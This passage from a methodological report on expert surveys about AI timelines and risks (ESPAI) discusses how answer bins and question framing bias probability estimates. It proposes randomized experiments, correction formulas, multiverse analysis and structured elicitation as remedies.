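| Middle 70% of respondents, middle answer | 7 to 50 years | 4% to 75% |
| Answers at the limits | "Never": none for the 50% date, about four for the 90% date | 0% within 10 years: at least 15% of people; 100% within 40 years: at most 15% |
| 50% point of the averaged curves | 17 years | 34 years |

Each arm's median has a sampling margin of about 10%, estimated roughly from the spread of the answers, but the 50% points of the two arms differ by a factor of two. A larger sample would shrink the margins but not the gap. Reporting only the combined figure with its sampling interval therefore makes that figure look much more precise than it is.

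Printing a question's full wording helps prevent misreadings, even by careful readers. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although its definition includes an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. If professional analysts misread the definition, some respondents probably did too.

For questions with bins, a report needs to give the number and edges of the bins instead of the points offered. Dreksler and colleagues show how to report results by arm, giving the mean, median, standard deviation, quartiles, confidence interval and number of answers for each group of respondents and each format.

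The share of answers at 0% matters because few respondents may have given an answer near the median. In 2022 the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but 25% of respondents gave 0% and 48% gave at least 10%, leaving only about a quarter in between.

The share of respondents answering "never" depends on how easy the survey makes that answer to give. Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box beside a list of years from 2012 to 5000, while ESPAI respondents had to think of typing the word. A report should state which format its survey used. It should also count discarded answers separately for each experimental arm. In 2023 the ESPAI team dropped about 8% of all milestone answers, compared with about 4% in 2022, mostly because the answers were incomplete or their probabilities fell over time.

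The last item is a check that answers about parts are consistent with answers about the whole. HLMI covers every task, so no single task or job should have a later date. In 2023, the forecasts for surgeons, AI researchers and FAOL were all later than the forecast for HLMI. The forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem was also later, at 27 years compared with 24 for HLMI, but this case is less clear because machines could surpass human mathematicians and still be unable to solve the famous problems. In its account of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts reported a failed check of this kind directly below the result for the question about losing control of AI, and offered two possible reasons.

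Few newspapers will print a table like this. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve instead of a single year, so that readers see the forecast as a range of probabilities. One sentence can show the effect of the question: "Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2040 or 2057, depending on the question format, and of doing every job by 2116."

### How to test the effect of the bins

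ESPAI has never varied the bins in its question about the long-run effects of HLMI, so we can only guess how much they affect the answers. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign respondents to two or more groups and ask each group to divide 100% among a different set of bins. They would also need to compare the groups on an event whose probability they can calculate in every group by adding up bins.

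Dates are a good place to start. Each respondent could estimate when HLMI will first exist, using one of two sets of five bins:

| Group | Bins |
|---|---|
| A | Before 2050; 2050–2074; 2075–2099; 2100 or later; never |
| B | Before 2035; 2035–2041; 2042–2049; 2050 or later; never |

One of group A's five bins covers the years before 2050, while three of group B's five do. If people lean towards giving every bin an equal share, with weight w on the equal split, group B's total for the years before 2050 should be 40w percentage points higher than group A's. Both groups have the same number of bins, so the difference can't come from one list being longer.

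Better still, the software could draw the edges at random for each person, keeping only the 2050 edge fixed, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary pair of scales. Analysts would plot each person's total for the years before 2050 against the equal share for those years and fit a straight line. The slope estimates w, and the intercept divided by 1 − w estimates the average answer without any pull. For example, a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of 36% would give an average of 40%.

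A second experiment would split a category in the five-outcome question. One group would see "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as now, and another would see "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes" as separate categories. This experiment would test something closer to the figure people care about, but its result would be harder to interpret. Listing extinction separately may make respondents think of new reasons it could happen, whereas splitting a range of years doesn't suggest new ways for an event to happen. The experiment would measure the effect of those new reasons together with the effect of splitting the category.

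A third experiment would test the catch-all bin. Some respondents would see "2100 or later" and "never" as separate bins, some would see them merged, and some would see no "never" at all. If respondents consider both possibilities in the merged bin, they should give it as much probability as the two separate bins get together. If they overlook "never" when it is missing, the probabilities in the other bins will rise proportionally, as they did when Fischhoff and colleagues removed branches from their diagram of car faults.

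The number of respondents needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 16 × (SD / d)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of the answers. It was 22 to 26 points for ESPAI's direct extinction questions, and the spread of the answers suggests about 34 for the chance of HLMI within 20 years. The table uses 23 for the bad outcome and 34 for the date.

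| Event and bins | Equal shares | People per group if w = 0.1 | People per group if w = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI before 2050: one bin of five, or three of five | 20%, 60% | 1,200 | 200 |
| Extremely bad outcome: one bin of five, or one of two | 20%, 50% | 940 | 160 |
| Extremely bad outcome: one bin of five, or two of six | 20%, 33% | 4,800 | 830 |

About 2,700 people answered the five-outcome question in 2023, so a survey of that size could run either of the first two tests with two groups of 1,350. With groups that size, splitting one category would reveal only a fairly strong pull toward the equal share. A smaller survey should use bins that change the equal share as much as possible.

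### Correcting for the bins afterwards

If w is known, the simple model also gives a correction. An answer r for an event that makes up k of n bins becomes

p = (r − w(k/n)) / (1 − w)

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) develops a fuller model of partition dependence for quantities such as dates and temperatures. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys for Continuous Variables* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses survey answers to estimate the bias from partition dependence. It corrects for that bias and for carryover, the influence of one answer on the next.

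For small probabilities, the result of such a correction depends almost entirely on w. ESPAI's figure for an extremely bad outcome, one of five bins, is 5%. The simple formula corrects it to 4.0% if w = 0.06 and to 0.3% if w = 0.24, and gives a negative probability if w is above 0.25. Because w varies so much between questions, analysts can't borrow its value from another survey.

They also cannot apply the average w to each person. Someone who answered 0% would get a negative probability, although her answer shows no sign of a pull. Correcting individual answers requires estimating how the pull varies between people, which takes several answers from each person or strong assumptions. The model is also too simple, as the inflation experiments showed. Any corrected figure should therefore appear beside the original, with the range that plausible values of w would give.

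### Running every reasonable analysis

Answer bins and question wording affect what people answer, and analysts' later choices also affect the published figure. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) propose running the analysis under every reasonable combination of those analytic choices and reporting all the results. When they did this for a published study of how women's fertility relates to their religious and political attitudes, some findings were significant only under some combinations.

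To estimate when machines will be able to do all human work, an analyst could use HLMI alone, FAOL alone, or both combined with either of two weightings. The analyst could also include either question format or both, and average the curves with the mean or the median, which makes 24 combinations. Fitting any of three standard types of curve in either of two ways, or using Adamczewski's flexible curves, would raise the total to 168. Adamczewski has published code for running variations like these, and AI Impacts plans to use it for future rounds.

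Adamczewski found that the type of curve hardly affects the combined forecast, so most of the 168 results would nearly duplicate the 24, and they would not all count equally as evidence. An analyst could make any cluster of dates look better supported by adding ten more types of curve. The share of analyses that support a claim is therefore not the probability that it is true. A multiverse is more useful for showing which choice changes the result most, which for ESPAI is the choice between tasks and occupations. It can't include questions that weren't in the survey, such as one where respondents give the risk of extinction as odds.

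### Asking fewer people more carefully

Engineers and regulators often get probabilities from experts through a formal protocol instead of a questionnaire. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator works with a small group of experts, who first judge the quantity privately, then compare their reasons and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. Roger Cooke's "classical model" keeps the judgments separate and gives more weight to experts who do well on related questions with known answers.

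These methods address several weaknesses of ESPAI. The experts have time to think, can ask what a definition means, and can see the curve their answers imply. AI Impacts partly addresses these weaknesses before each survey by having test respondents think aloud about what the questions mean.

A protocol costs far more per person, so it usually covers only a handful of experts, and the choice of experts matters a great deal. Discussion can spread one persuasive expert's mistake to the whole group. Cooke's weights need test questions that resemble the real one, but nobody knows whether accuracy about next year's AI systems carries over to HLMI. When every expert goes through the same steps with the same definition, there is also no comparison group. Even if the experts agree closely on a date, the results can't be used to tell whether a different protocol would have moved it by decades.

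A large survey could add the feedback step with little extra work. After a respondent gives her three dates, the software could show her what they imply in the other format, such as a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and let her revise them. Respondents asked for probabilities by fixed years would see the dates their answers imply. If the two groups' revised answers were much closer together, that would suggest that people have a view that the formats distort. If they stayed 17 years apart, that would suggest that most people accept whatever curve their first answers produced.
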